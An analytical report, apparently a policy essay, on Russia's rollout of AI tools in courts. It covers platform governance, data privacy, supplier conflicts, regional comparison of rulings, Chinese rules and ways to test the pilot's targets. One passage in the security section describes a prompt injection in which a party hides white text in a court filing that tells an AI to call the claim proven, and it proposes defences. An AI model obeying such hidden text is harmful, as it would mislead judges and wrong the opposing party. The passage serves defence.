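Order No. 73-P, which Krasnov signed on 13 November 2026, makes the state information system Digital Justice the common base for court work. Each dispute will have a "digital court case", and the system will connect courts with the parties, other public bodies and state databases. The AI Concept sets how far and in what way AI may operate on it. CNews reports that courts will still accept paper, to avoid "digital discrimination".

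The order assigns the work to the Judicial Department and two directorates of the Supreme Court, one for information technology and one for systematising legislation and analysing judicial practice. The officials who study how lower courts rule will therefore help shape the system those courts work in. Krasnov kept supervision of the order.

A bill would give the platform a basis in law. The Supreme Court's Plenum adopted it on 24 November, and it had reached the State Duma by the next morning, according to РАПСИ. The Ministry of Digital Development would build the system together with the Judicial Department, which would then operate it, Garant reports. The bill also provides for requirements for the hardware, software and services that courts use. The passage quoted by РАПСИ assigns the task of setting them to "the information system", but presumably the department would do it.

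A ministry would help build the courts' main working tool, even though public bodies are parties to a great many cases. Executive bodies run court technology in other countries too, and this need not compromise anyone if the ministry's staff cannot open case files. The limits on AI are a greater weakness, because they will apparently remain in the AI Concept rather than become law, even if parliament passes the bill.

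Digital Justice replaces a system called Pravosudie ("Justice"), in use since 2002, which CNews describes as a failure that cost billions of roubles. The bill's explanatory note says that existing systems mostly automate separate operations, exchange data poorly and do not fully meet the rules on security and replacing foreign technology. Senator Maxim Kavdzharadze also pointed to obsolete equipment and uneven progress between regions, according to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. Officials hope that common standards will make the technology safer and cheaper, according to the subtitle of Независимая газета's *Цифровизацию правосудия продолжат централизованно* (2026).

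Central control could improve security, because one competent team can repair a flaw for every court at once, which hundreds of local administrators cannot. But a single bad setting would also affect every court. The AI Concept also covers the review of rulings by higher courts, CNews reports, so an appeal court might check a ruling with the same model that helped to draft it. If the model makes the same mistake about a contract both times, the second check adds little.

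Krasnov said on 25 November that the courts would move to the platform "in the near future", according to РАПСИ. Officials have explained the division of work only in part:

| Question | What officials have said | What their published remarks leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The Supreme Court's chairman, through the two plans | Who may change the standing instructions given to a model |
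| Who runs the servers? | The Judicial Department will operate Digital Justice | Whether the AI models run on the same servers, and whether suppliers have access |
| Who trains the models? | The models learn from Supreme Court positions and leading rulings | The suppliers, the versions and the rest of the training data |
| Who sees the logs? | The system will record every interaction | Who may read the records, for what purpose and for how long |

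In June the Judicial Department set up an expert advisory council on court technology, РАПСИ reports. The council could put these questions to the department, but it would be a poor substitute for an outside auditor because the department created it.

### Personal data and closed networks

A court file may contain medical records, bank statements, children's names or the address of someone hiding from a violent relative. Courts remove many of these details before publishing a ruling, but a tool that compares the documents in a case needs most of them left in.

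Russia's personal data law allows processing for the administration of justice and generally requires operators to keep databases of Russian citizens' data in Russia. Article 16 restricts decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing. That would be another obstacle to a ruling made by software, but it hardly affects a draft that a judge signs. The law also doesn't settle where the text of a case goes when a judge asks for a summary.

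| Where the model runs | What the supplier could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's public service | The question and every document the user uploads | Confidential text leaves the court |
| On separate servers that the supplier manages | Possibly everything, depending on the contract and the technical controls | The supplier's administrators may have access |
| On the courts' own servers, in a network closed to the internet | Nothing in normal operation | The courts must buy and maintain the equipment, and insiders can still misuse it |

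The third arrangement is the safest for case files. Officials have promised domestic AI, but neither Krasnov nor Kunev has said in reported remarks which arrangement the pilot uses. A Russian model run by a Russian company on a badly protected server can be less safe than a publicly downloadable foreign model on an isolated server. "Domestic" can also describe a model built on a foreign one. The Russian bank T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The policy also has a political purpose. In his February speech to Putin, Krasnov described the courts' development as part of a national effort to strengthen sovereignty and technological independence, according to the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation.

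Security is a weakness of the present systems. Krasnov told Российская газета in October that they have unreliable connections, fail constantly and are vulnerable to cyberattack. In October 2024 an attack put Pravosudie out of action for weeks. The American cybersecurity news site The Record reported the following spring that, according to Russian state auditors, about a third of Pravosudie's archive of court files had disappeared. Digital Justice is to take in data from Pravosudie, the commercial courts and other systems. Keeping more data in one place is convenient for judges but also makes it a more valuable target, so separate backups matter at least as much as the choice of model.

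Language models can be manipulated through the text they process, a risk that older software did not have. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology in the Judicial Process* (2025), by the legal researcher Anton Chudesenko, warns that hacking or manipulation of AI could lead to wrong decisions, and calls for controls on what it can do. A party could manipulate a model without breaking into the system, by filing a document with a line in tiny white letters that instructs any AI system to describe the claim as fully proven. A person would not notice the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text and might follow it. A closed network would not prevent this, because the court itself loads the document. Developers can compare the visible page with the extracted text, and they can test the tool with hidden instructions before judges use it.

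Training a model on unredacted files raises a separate privacy problem, because the model may memorise parts of them and repeat a name or diagnosis in an unrelated case. Engineers cannot simply delete that record from the model. A model that only looks files up avoids this problem, provided that the court restricts each file to the judge and staff on the case. Kunev's plan to work from verified Supreme Court decisions suggests that legal search, at least, need not involve training on private files. But suppliers would find the drafts that judges correct very useful for improving a model, and those drafts contain both personal data and the judge's unfinished reasoning.

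The Supreme Court's risk matrix may cover these dangers as well as hallucinations. Such a matrix normally lists each danger with its likelihood, its severity and the measure meant to reduce it. The press accounts do not give the ratings or name the people who must act on them. A useful entry for the hidden instruction above, for example, might require tests before each update, name the official who can switch the tool off, and set out what happens to drafts already produced.

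### A supplier that also goes to court

Russia's Supreme Court described the October session at Sberbank's corporate university. The session does not show that the bank supplies the pilot, but the possibility matters because Sberbank regularly sues borrowers who fall behind on their loans.

A bank that supplied the courts' AI could have a conflict of interest without interfering in any ruling. If its engineers could read the logs, they might learn which defences judges take seriously in loan disputes. If they tuned the search, they could decide how high rulings that favour borrowers appear in the results. An honest supplier might skew the rankings by accident, for example by testing the tool mostly on claims that the bank won.

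Russian procedural codes require judges to step aside if they have an interest in a case. A court can replace a judge in one case, but it would be much harder to replace the software in every case that involves its supplier. Other large technology companies also go to court, so choosing another supplier would not remove the problem. The rules need to bar any supplier's staff from accessing live cases or logs, make the contract public, and require someone other than the supplier to test the tool. Spending is also hard to track at present, since CNews reports that the budget for the AI Concept has not been specified.

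Staff could test whether the system favours its supplier by running 500 closed loan cases through it twice, once with the bank's real name and once with an invented lender's. Models do not always give the same answer, so a few pairs will differ by chance, but those differences should favour each name about equally often. If the draft favours the lender only under its real name in 20 pairs, and only under the invented name in two, the courts would have reason to investigate.

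### Comparing rulings across regions

Control of the platform also gives the Supreme Court a view of the lower courts that it has never had. Krasnov's comparison of regions, which Российская газета lists among his priorities for AI, and Kunev's study of overturned rulings would both draw on that view. Krasnov also wants to respond to inconsistencies more quickly, according to the Supreme Court's undated English account, *Igor Krasnov held a meeting with the Chairpersons of federal courts*.

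The case for doing this is strong. Two tenants with the same contract and the same complaint should not get opposite results because they live in different regions. At present the Supreme Court may learn that courts are split only when somebody has the money and patience to appeal that far, and small claims rarely get there. A program that compares thousands of them could reveal a split within weeks. The Court could then publish an explanation, as supreme courts ordinarily do, which would help people who never appealed.

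A fair comparison between regions has to account for differences in their cases. Russian courts can reduce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the harm. Suppose that courts in two regions reduce it for 80 per cent of individuals and 20 per cent of companies (invented figures). If individuals make up 80 per cent of defendants in the first region and 20 per cent in the second, courts will reduce the penalty in 68 per cent of cases in the first and 32 per cent in the second. The regions will appear to differ sharply even though every judge follows the same practice. A person needs to read a sample of the cases before anyone concludes that a region's courts have departed from the usual practice.

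The comparison matters more under a recent law that gives the Plenum's explanations "guiding" status for the courts and lets the Plenum hear reports from heads of courts. Soviet law used the same word for Supreme Court explanations that bound every lower court. Krasnov told Российская газета that the hearings will take place when necessary, will mainly assess how courts follow the explanations, and will not reduce judges' independence. No official has announced that AI will supply figures for these hearings, but a program that compares rulings with the Supreme Court's positions would produce figures well suited to them.

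A court chairman who expects to answer for deviations has a reason to discourage them. Judges may then choose the software's answer even where the facts justify another, without anyone instructing them to. *The Judiciary in the Context of the Digital Transformation* (2026), an article on Krasnov's initiatives, combines the aim of uniform practice with strict human control over decisions. But a judge who controls each decision may still feel pressure from a system that counts disagreements. Fewer disagreements would also leave the Supreme Court with fewer unusual rulings to learn from, including those that show that its own position is mistaken.

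Kunev responds to the fear of surveillance by saying that the analysis concerns trends and does not assess a particular judge's work by a single indicator, according to РАПСИ. Chance alone can make a judge look bad on a single indicator, which supports his second point. If 1,000 equally good judges each had 100 rulings reviewed, and each ruling had a 5 per cent chance of being overturned, about 28 of the judges would have ten or more rulings overturned, at least twice the average.

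His assurance does not, however, rule out assessing a judge by several indicators together. He also said that the analysis could determine the subjects of targeted training programmes, and to target training, somebody has to know which courts or judges make a given mistake. This may be benign, since a judge who keeps miscalculating time limits should get help, but the same information could also influence a promotion.

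### How independent the courts are now

The danger of such a tool depends on how freely judges can already disagree with their superiors. The authorities say they can do so freely. The constitution guarantees judicial independence, and Krasnov told the court chairmen that governors, federal inspectors, state corporations and the Judicial Department, which will operate Digital Justice, must not influence decisions. He said judges must rely only on the law and the Supreme Court's practice, so the Supreme Court may still guide their decisions.

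Outside observers have long questioned the independence of Russia's judiciary. Olga Kudeshkina, a judge of the Moscow City Court, lost her post in 2004 after publicly alleging that the court's chairwoman had pressured her in a criminal case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009, by four votes to three, that the dismissal violated her freedom of expression. Russia left that court's jurisdiction in 2022, so a judge in her position today could not bring a case there.

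The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, raised concerns about court chairmen's power over judges after a mission to Russia in 2010. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, voiced similar concerns after her visit in 2013. In 2023 Mariana Katzarova, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, reported a lack of judicial independence in connection with the repression of government critics. Russia rejects her mandate and did not let her visit.

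Kathryn Hendley argues in *Everyday Law in Russia* (2017) that courts handle most ordinary disputes according to the law, but that politics can decide cases that interest powerful people. The political scientist Peter Solomon has described how Russian courts evaluate judges partly by how often higher courts overturn their decisions, which gives judges a reason to write what those courts expect. Russia's Constitutional Court held in 2011 that an ordinary judicial error is not by itself a ground for disciplining a judge, but a judge can still miss a promotion without any disciplinary case.

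Much of this evidence predates Krasnov, who became chairman in 2025 after more than five years as prosecutor general, and none of it concerns the AI tools. It is still relevant to them because, if chairmen already influence judges' careers and reversals already count against judges, a program that finds deviations would give chairmen a faster and more detailed version of a measure they already know. The comparison could do a lot of good in a dispute over a utility bill, where nobody powerful cares about the result, but the risk is greatest in cases that matter to the state.

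Russian courts acquit well under 1 per cent of criminal defendants, so a program that treats the usual outcome as the right one would flag nearly every acquittal as an anomaly. The Supreme Court could use the same program to find judges who rubber-stamp extensions of detention. Whoever writes the program's instructions decides what it looks for, which is a good reason to publish those instructions.

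### Separating help from supervision

Four safeguards would do most to keep the tools on the side of help:

| Safeguard | What the rule should require | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Only the judge and authorised staff see queries and drafts in a case; chairmen and suppliers do not | Ask for the list of roles and the number of times administrators opened a log |
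| Logs open to audit | Auditors from outside the Judicial Department examine a sample, including every access by an administrator | Read the published audit |
| Published model versions | The courts announce each change to a model, its instructions or its legal database | Put the same test questions to the old and new versions |
| Right not to use the tool | A judge may refuse without giving reasons, and nobody counts refusals against a judge | Compare promotions and complaints for users and non-users |

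The audit is of little use if the operator can rewrite the log first. The standard remedy is for the system to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. The department could send the latest hash to an outside body every evening, so that it could not later alter that day's record unnoticed. The outside body would receive only a string of characters, which reveals nothing about any case.

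Removing judges' names from the statistics would not protect everyone. A magistrates' court district has only one magistrate, so the district's figures would identify that person. In a small district court, colleagues could easily guess which judge a figure described. The analysis could report figures only for groups of, say, 20 or more judges, and the Supreme Court's researchers could read individual rulings with the judge's name and court removed. Judges could still get feedback by privately comparing their own work with the average, without their superiors seeing the result.

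The right to refuse would be awkward for the Supreme Court because it has a target of having nearly all judges use AI regularly. A chairman who has to meet that target will know which few judges have not logged in. The Supreme Court could instead count how many judges have working access and adequate training, and let each judge decide when the tool is useful.

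## What courts in China and elsewhere have learned

Three days before his remarks on the regional tests appeared, Krasnov was in Beijing to see how Chinese courts use AI. On 21 October he and Zhang Jun, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, signed a new version of an agreement between their courts. The agreement has no end date, according to the Russian business magazine Профиль. The Moscow Times reports that the courts will exchange case law, analytical material and experience of court administration. According to РАПСИ, the agreement also covers digital technology and staff training. Krasnov also proposed a cooperation plan for 2027–2028 with specific AI projects, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

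Профиль describes the deal in its headline as the joint introduction of AI, which seems too strong. The reported terms cover sharing experience and do not commit China to supplying software or Russia to using it.

Ведомости reports that Krasnov made a similar proposal to China's justice minister, He Rong. Krasnov mentioned Chinese work on a round-the-clock legal service that combines offices, a hotline and websites, and is meant to use AI to advise people and support their cases. One advantage of a ministry over a court in this role is that it will not later decide the case of the person it advises. Kunev's planned service for Russian applicants lacks that separation.

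Krasnov ended the trip at Shanghai's High People's Court, which showed him practical examples of AI. In its report on the visit, РАПСИ repeats his earlier statement that five Russian regions are testing five domestic language models. This probably explains part of the confusion over the pilot's size. Kunev linked the figure of 21 regions to speech recognition, so the language models may be on trial in only about a quarter of them. Krasnov said the models also contain academic dictionaries of Russian, and that all this lets them analyse large amounts of court data "without errors". Dictionaries can improve a model's spelling, but they don't help with checking whether a ruling supports a legal argument.

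### Two sets of Chinese rules

In Beijing, Krasnov praised new Chinese rules as a clear signal, above all to the technology sector, that the era of uncontrolled generative AI is over. The rules are mainly for deciding lawsuits about AI, although РАПСИ introduces them as rules on AI in court proceedings.

China's Supreme People's Court published these rules, in 24 articles, on 7 September 2026. Unless a statute provides otherwise, people who cause harm with AI are liable only if they were at fault. Cloning an identifiable person's face or voice normally requires that person's consent. A company whose chatbot defames someone is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. Other articles cover self-driving cars, patents and open-source software. The part most useful to Russian judges concerns parties who use AI to gather evidence improperly or who submit false material. The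 court's summary of the 24 articles includes nothing on how judges themselves may use AI.

For that, China has an older document, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Like the Russian AI Concept, it is court policy and not a statute. It supports a wide range of uses:

| Area | Uses that the 2022 rules support |
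|---|---|
| Deciding cases | Finding laws and similar cases, reviewing evidence, drafting and checking legal documents |
| Paperwork | Sorting electronic files, extracting case details, separating simple cases from complex ones, producing records |
| Managing courts | Warning when a ruling departs from the usual standard, looking for irregularities and signs of corruption |
| Serving the public | Suggesting ways to settle a dispute, answering questions, forecasting the result of a lawsuit |

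Most importantly, the rules prohibit AI from ever making a judicial decision in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are for reference only, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. The rules also prohibit illegal AI products and require courts to protect state secrets and personal data and to keep their tools free of discrimination.

China's rule lets users refuse AI assistance and stop using a tool at any time. It is unclear how much this protects Chinese judges, since their superiors may expect everyone to use the system. Neither Krasnov nor Kunev has promised Russian judges the same right in reported remarks.

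The Chinese rules let AI help review evidence, which many people would consider central to a judge's work. They distinguish between suggesting and deciding but do not specify how closely a judge must check a suggestion before adopting it. Krasnov told Zhang that the two countries' principles largely coincide, and the Russian principles do draw the same distinction and also leave the required level of checking unspecified.

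China's top court apparently thinks the 2022 rules are no longer enough. On 20 November 2026 the Supreme People's Court reported that it had held two meetings to discuss draft rules on AI-assisted adjudication. It consulted legislators, scholars, two lawyers and officials from many state bodies, including the police ministry and the prosecution service. One participant wanted the court to hear from more front-line judges. Others suggested ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. Another suggestion was a separate chapter listing prohibited uses.

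### Smart courts, step by step

In China, a "smart court" is one that handles cases, enforcement, public services and management through connected digital systems. The Supreme People's Court opened its Smart Court laboratory on 31 December 2019. According to Sputnik, the laboratory trains an AI platform that draws on hundreds of millions of legal documents.

At the Beijing Financial Court, Krasnov saw a system that turns a scanned application into the required electronic form and analyses the applicant's arguments. According to The Moscow Times, the laboratory's platform handles later steps by summarising court documents, searching legislation, selecting relevant past cases, keeping transcripts of hearings and drafting rulings. These tasks are nearly the same as those in the Russian plans, so the same mistakes could occur in China.

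The Beijing Financial Court's system goes further than the tools Kunev described by forecasting the outcome and scoring the likelihood of a ruling in the applicant's favour. Such a forecast can appear accurate because people act on it. Suppose judges working alone would uphold 45 out of 100 claims, but the system gives each claim a 30 per cent chance. If the judges see the scores and reject a third of the claims they would have upheld, 30 will succeed. The forecast will then match the results, but only because it changed 15 rulings. A court can avoid this by hiding the score from the judge, or at least by testing the system on cases that judges decided without it.

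Deviation warnings come at the end of the process. The 2022 rules do not explain how they work, but a program of this kind would normally collect past cases classed as similar, calculate the usual range of results and raise an alert if a new ruling falls outside it. The number of alerts depends on where the developer sets the limit. A program that flags the 5 per cent of rulings furthest from the usual result will do so even in a court where every ruling is right. At that rate, a Russian magistrate deciding 490 cases a month would receive about 25 alerts.

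Chinese deviation warnings may reach a judge's superior as well as the judge, because the 2022 rules place them under court management, next to inspections for irregularities and corruption, and not in the article on helping judges with their cases. In November the Supreme People's Court also stressed that court presidents and division heads have a duty to supervise. If Russia copied both the warnings and their place in court management, Kunev's promise that the analysis will study trends and not individual judges would become much harder to keep.

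Some of what Krasnov saw in Beijing involves little AI. He asked whether China had unenforced judgments, and Zhang described a database that shows which ones the courts have enforced and which are proving hard to enforce. Banks disclose a debtor's funds, judges can follow progress, and people who do not comply go on a public list of defaulters. Such a system depends mainly on accurate records and information from banks. Russia could build much of it without a language model, though bailiffs rather than judges enforce rulings there.

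### A claim of 30 to 40 per cent

Sputnik's report on the visit says AI helps Chinese judges cut the time they spend by 30–40 per cent. It does not explain how the figure was calculated, how many judges it covers or what periods it compares. The figure is also an official claim about a state system, so it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in Russia.

The claim is also ambiguous. If AI cut all of a magistrate's work by 30–40 per cent, an average case would take 12 to 14 minutes instead of 20. But the wording links the saving to automating routine procedures. If those procedures take up half of the working day and AI shortens only them, the total saving is 15–20 per cent, or three to four minutes per case. It would be smaller still if the figure left out the time judges spend checking the results.

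Another problem is that smart courts introduced several changes at once. A judge who moves from paper to searchable electronic files will save time even without AI. To isolate the effect of AI, a study would need to compare judges who use the AI tools with judges who have the same electronic files but don't use the tools. The American studies of risk scores did compare decisions made with and without a machine's advice, so they are better evidence than the Chinese figure of how judges behave.

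Chinese officials have been more cautious than the figure suggests. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that in March Zhang told the national legislature that work on AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Participants in the November meetings agreed that quality and a sense of fairness must come first, and that courts must not pursue efficiency alone. They also warned against pushing ahead blindly for publicity or to be first, which suggests that some may have been tempted to do so. These statements come from the court's own account, which also mentions initial successes but doesn't describe them.

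China's newest AI tools for courts, which resemble the ones Russia wants, are still experimental. Nearly seven years after the laboratory opened, the Supreme People's Court is testing its own large language model in only some intermediate and basic courts, the two lowest of China's four levels, while it drafts the rules. Older AI tools are far more widespread, and the *AI Justice Atlas*, the Oxford Institute's survey, describes AI use in Chinese criminal justice as nationwide.

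Russia aims to give every court access less than ten months after approving its AI Concept. Russian courts benefit from starting later, because the models available now are much better than those of 2019 and need less special engineering. But better models do not shorten the time needed to train judges, connect courts with poor equipment or find out how the tools fail on real files.

### Where other rules draw the line

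In 2025 the Maritime Court of Xiamen, a port city in south-east China, ruled on a lawyer's use of AI in civil proceedings and required full disclosure. It then issued trial guidelines for everyone who takes part in a case, according to the *AI Justice Atlas*. This goes beyond the Russian Plenum's instruction of May 2026, which covers evidence obtained with AI. A lawyer in Xiamen who used a chatbot to find case law would presumably have to disclose that as well, giving the judge a reason to look up each citation. Lawyers' disclosures don't reveal the court's own use of AI. The 2022 rules require a tool's capabilities and limits to be clear to its users, but do not expressly require a judge to tell the parties about it.

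Ukraine's code of judicial ethics bars judges from using AI to assess evidence or make decisions. This would rule out much of what China allows, and arguably a Russian tool that looks for contradictions in evidence. But such a strict rule is hard to enforce, because a judge can use a chatbot at home without leaving a trace in the court's system.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help a judge research or apply the law as high-risk, which means they are allowed but carry additional duties. Systems for purely ancillary administrative work fall outside that category. The Act does not govern Russian courts, but its distinction is useful for sorting the Russian tasks. These include distributing cases among judges by specialisation and workload, a task The Moscow Times attributes to the AI Concept.

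| Russian task | Likely category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | Ancillary | The software writes down what people said |
| Turning a transcript into a formal record | Borderline | The software also chooses how to describe events in legal terms |
| Checking attachments and fees | Ancillary | It compares files and sums with fixed requirements |
| Distributing cases among judges | Ancillary if it follows fixed rules | It organises work, although the choice of judge can affect the result |
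| Filling in payment orders | Ancillary if it only copies details | The magistrate still has to check that there is no dispute |
| Summarising files and finding contradictions | High-risk | It influences which facts the judge applies the law to |
| Searching laws and past rulings | High-risk | This is legal research |
| Drafting reasons | High-risk | The text applies the law to the case |
| Checking a draft against Supreme Court positions | High-risk | It suggests how the judge should read the law |
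| Showing the usual sentences | High-risk | It helps the judge choose a punishment |

This is one reading of the Act's distinction, and a lawyer could dispute several rows. But most of the uses Krasnov listed in October fall on the high-risk side. Searching case law and finding contradictions in a case both affect how a judge understands it, and only the hearing record is mostly clerical. Russian officials often describe the whole project as relief from technical work, which fits transcription much better than the other uses.

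The European categories have a weakness because they sort tools by purpose rather than by the harm their errors could cause. A missing "not" in a transcript can decide a case, whereas a judge may ignore a poor search result. Russia would therefore need strict accuracy checks for transcription even if it adopted these categories.

### What Russia can borrow

The Chinese rule on refusing AI and the proposal to test a system before, during and after its introduction could both work in Russia almost unchanged, because neither depends on Chinese law or technology. China's choice to run its model inside the courts' internal network is also relevant. A participant in the November meetings argued that this makes the system safer and protects it from contaminated information.

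Findings about people's attention should also apply fairly well to Russia. The experiments on machine advice involved doctors, students and judges in several countries, and there is little reason to think that tired Russian magistrates are better than they were at spotting mistakes in fluent text.

Results for particular software are much less likely to apply in Russia. A system that transcribes Chinese accurately may do badly with Russian, and a model trained on Chinese statutes would have to be trained on Russian law. The laboratory's platform also has hundreds of millions of documents to search, while Russia has lost part of its electronic court archive. Time savings depend on how many files are already electronic, how many cases are routine and how much checking the judges do.

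The effects of deviation warnings depend most on local conditions. The same software may prompt judges to correct a mistake if they can safely defend an unusual ruling, but push them towards the usual result if they cannot.

The new agreement covers the exchange of analytical material, so Krasnov's court could ask for the calculation behind the 30–40 per cent figure, the error rates in the current Chinese trial and the number of deviation warnings that judges rejected. If China has those figures and shares them, they would be more useful to the Russian pilot than another demonstration.

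## How to tell whether the pilot works

The AI Concept sets seven numerical targets for 2030, and Парламентская газета lists them all. These targets are the clearest public account of what the Supreme Court would count as success. CNews does not describe the "special metrics" planned for the first results.

### The seven targets

| Target for 2030 | What it measures | What it misses | How courts could meet it without better justice |
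|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% of judges use AI services regularly | How widely judges have taken up the tools | Whether the tools help | Judges log in because their chairman checks |
| Over 90% of hearing records prepared with AI | How widely secretaries use transcription | Accuracy, and the time spent on corrections | Secretaries sign the software's text with little checking |
| 30–50% of procedural documents drafted with AI | The volume of generated text | Whether the text is right, and whether it needed AI | Courts generate summonses that a template could already produce |
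| At least 80% of drafts approved without major edits | How often judges leave a draft alone | Errors that judges overlook | Judges sign without reading |
| Over 90% accuracy in analysing evidence and finding contradictions | Unclear without a definition | Possibly every contradiction the tool fails to flag | Testers choose easy files |
| Simple cases 20–30% faster | Time until the ruling | How carefully the judge considered the case | Judges rush, or the caseload falls |
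| Complaints and overturned or changed rulings down 15–20% | How often parties complain and higher courts step in | Errors that nobody appeals | Litigants give up |

Krasnov told TASS that AI should save judges time and make the process "more open, effective and fair", according to Vesti. The targets cover speed but not openness, and only the one on complaints and overturned rulings has much to do with fairness. The list is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about conveyor justice, since court chairmen will have seven more figures to meet.

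The press has interpreted the accuracy target in different ways. Говорит Москва's *«Ъ»: к 2030 году более 90% судей в РФ будут применять* cites a Коммерсантъ article saying that AI will take over the analysis of evidence "almost completely", and so treats 90 per cent as a share of the work. Парламентская газета treats it as a level of accuracy, which could mean precision or something else.

The speed target is ambiguous too. The Russian word *sroki* normally refers to the days between filing and ruling, and for most of those days nobody is working on the case. In simplified civil procedure, for example, the parties have at least 30 days to submit their documents. AI could halve a judge's work on such a case and hardly change the date of the decision.

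### Why careless judges score higher

The target for approved drafts is the most worrying, because a court can improve its score by checking less. In a hypothetical case, software drafts 1,000 documents, 100 of which contain a serious error, such as a wrong sum or an ignored defence. Judges make major edits to every draft in which they catch an error.

| How judges review the drafts | Drafts approved without major edits | 80% target | Serious errors signed |
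|---|---|---|---|
| They catch 80 of the 100 errors | 920 (92%) | Met | 20 |
| They catch none | 1,000 (100%) | Met | 100 |
| They catch all 100 and rewrite another 120 drafts whose reasoning they disagree with | 780 (78%) | Missed | 0 |

The court that signs every error gets a perfect score, and the only court that signs none misses the target.

If the software were worse, the target would push judges to approve drafts with serious errors. If 300 of the 1,000 drafts contained a serious error, judges who caught them all could approve at most 700. They could reach 800 only by approving at least 100 of the flawed drafts.

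The evaluation also depends heavily on what counts as a major edit. A program that measured edits by their length would count restoring a missing "not" as minor, though it may reverse a ruling, and rewriting a page of procedural history as major, though it may change nothing that matters.

The approval rate would be useful alongside an estimate of how many signed documents contain serious errors. To get that estimate, someone has to check for errors in the drafts that judges approved.

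### What a fall in appeals could mean

Парламентская газета describes the last target as a cut in the *number* of complaints and of overturned or changed rulings, and gives no starting year. Civil cases fell by almost 23 per cent in 2025, before the regional pilot began. If complaints had fallen at the same rate, the courts would have met the complaints half of the target within a year without AI. Complaints probably fell less, because people seldom appeal over an undisputed tax debt, but the target should still be a share of rulings and should compare cases of the same type.

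Even a share can mislead. Here are three versions of an invented court that issues 10,000 rulings, assuming that higher courts correct every serious error that a party appeals:

| | Before AI | Better rulings | Discouraged litigants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings with a serious error | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| Share of these that parties appeal | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Rulings overturned | 200 | 160 | 160 |
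| Serious errors that stand | 200 | 160 | 240 |

Overturned rulings fall by 20 per cent in both of the later versions, so both meet the target, but the court makes fewer mistakes in only one of them. In the other, it makes as many mistakes as before and fewer of them are corrected.

Litigants might decide not to appeal because a long, fluent ruling looks impossible to challenge, or because a court service rated their prospects as poor. The fee for an individual's appeal in a civil case also rose from 150 roubles to 3,000 in September 2024, so comparing appeal rates with those of earlier years would mix the effect of the fee with that of AI. To tell whether appeals are rarer because rulings have improved or because litigants are discouraged, the courts could have lawyers review a sample of rulings that nobody appealed, and ask the losing parties why they did not appeal.

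### A sound test, in order

Judging the pilot requires a record of results from before it started. The ten first-stage regions have already begun, but part of their baseline still exists. Criminal courts have had to record audio since 2019, so reviewers can check the secretaries' old records against the audio. Listening to ten random minutes from each of 500 hearings would mean 83 hours of audio and perhaps 250 hours of work, or six weeks for one person. This would show how many errors secretaries made without AI, which is the fair standard for the software. Working time is harder to reconstruct. Magistrates in courts that have not started would need to record how many minutes they spend on each case for a couple of weeks.

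A baseline cannot show what caused a later change.

**Compare with similar courts outside the pilot.** Say that simple cases in the pilot courts fall from 40 days to 30, a cut of 25 per cent that meets the target. If similar courts without the tools go from 40 days to 34 over the same period, six of the ten days have other causes, such as new procedures or filled vacancies. AI's contribution is then about four days, or 10 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

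Comparing how long cases take in pilot and non-pilot courts requires little beyond an analyst's time, since courts already record when cases begin and end. The two groups need similar caseloads, vacancies, equipment and types of case. But if officials chose pilot courts with good microphones and enthusiastic chairmen, those courts might have improved faster anyway, and an analyst could not fully correct for the chairmen's enthusiasm.

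Randomizing the order of the staged rollout would solve that problem. Of the 89 regions Russia claims, 68 were outside the pilot in autumn 2026. The Supreme Court could divide them at random into four groups of 17 and give one group access each quarter, starting in the second quarter of 2027. The groups still waiting would serve as a comparison for those already using the tools. The last group would get access nine months after the first, well before 2030. Randomizing by courthouse would be better still, because there are far more courthouses than regions and one unusual region could not distort the result.

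This method has worked before in a court in Dakar, Senegal, which introduced a procedural reform in one chamber after another. *The Speed of Justice* (2023), by the economists Florence Kondylis and Mattea Stein, found that the pre-trial stage became shorter, with no sign that the quality of decisions suffered.

The current schedule would waste this opportunity because it gives every court access in the quarter after the formal pilot. That is also too soon to learn much from appeals. A party in a civil case normally has a month to appeal from the day the court adopts the full ruling, and the higher court may take another two months. Higher courts would therefore decide the first appeals against rulings made in March 2027 at about the time every court received the tools.

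**Independent lawyers should check rulings blind.** They should come from outside the Supreme Court, the Judicial Department and the supplier. They would receive identically formatted rulings from courts with and without the tools, along with the case files, because they can't tell from a ruling alone whether it left out an argument. Two lawyers would assess each ruling separately, and a third would settle disagreements. At the end, all of them should guess which rulings involved AI, since guessing much better than chance would mean the test was not really blind.

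Blind review takes the most work of any step. If serious errors fell from 10 per cent of rulings to 6, reviewers would need about 720 rulings from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If two lawyers each spent an hour on every ruling, the review would take 2,880 hours, or two months' work for nine people. With only 100 rulings per group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. A blind review can show whether rulings got better or worse, including those that nobody appealed, but not whether the judge or the software was at fault.

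**Planting known errors** in drafts would show how often judges catch them. The Lebedev university's classes may already have part of the material. If 200 judges each reviewed ten drafts from closed cases, two of which contained a planted error, the reviews would take about 670 hours in total at twenty minutes a draft. They would show what share of the planted errors judges catch, to within roughly five percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if some judges are much better at it than others.

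That rate is the number missing from the 80 per cent target. If judges find 60 per cent of planted errors, and the log shows that they corrected 60 serious errors in 1,000 real drafts, the drafts probably contained about 100 (60 ÷ 0.6). The judges therefore missed about 40 and signed the drafts containing them. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, and it is too low if they are harder to notice.

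The courts should announce which measures of success they will use before they collect results, so that nobody can later pick the flattering ones. Afterwards they should publish the error rates for each tool and region, the serious mistakes with personal details removed, and the tools they withdrew. This would cost little, but it may embarrass officials. A court in Vologda could then check its own records for a fault that a court in Tambov had found, and outsiders could tell whether the same fault kept recurring.

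### What the authorities have published so far

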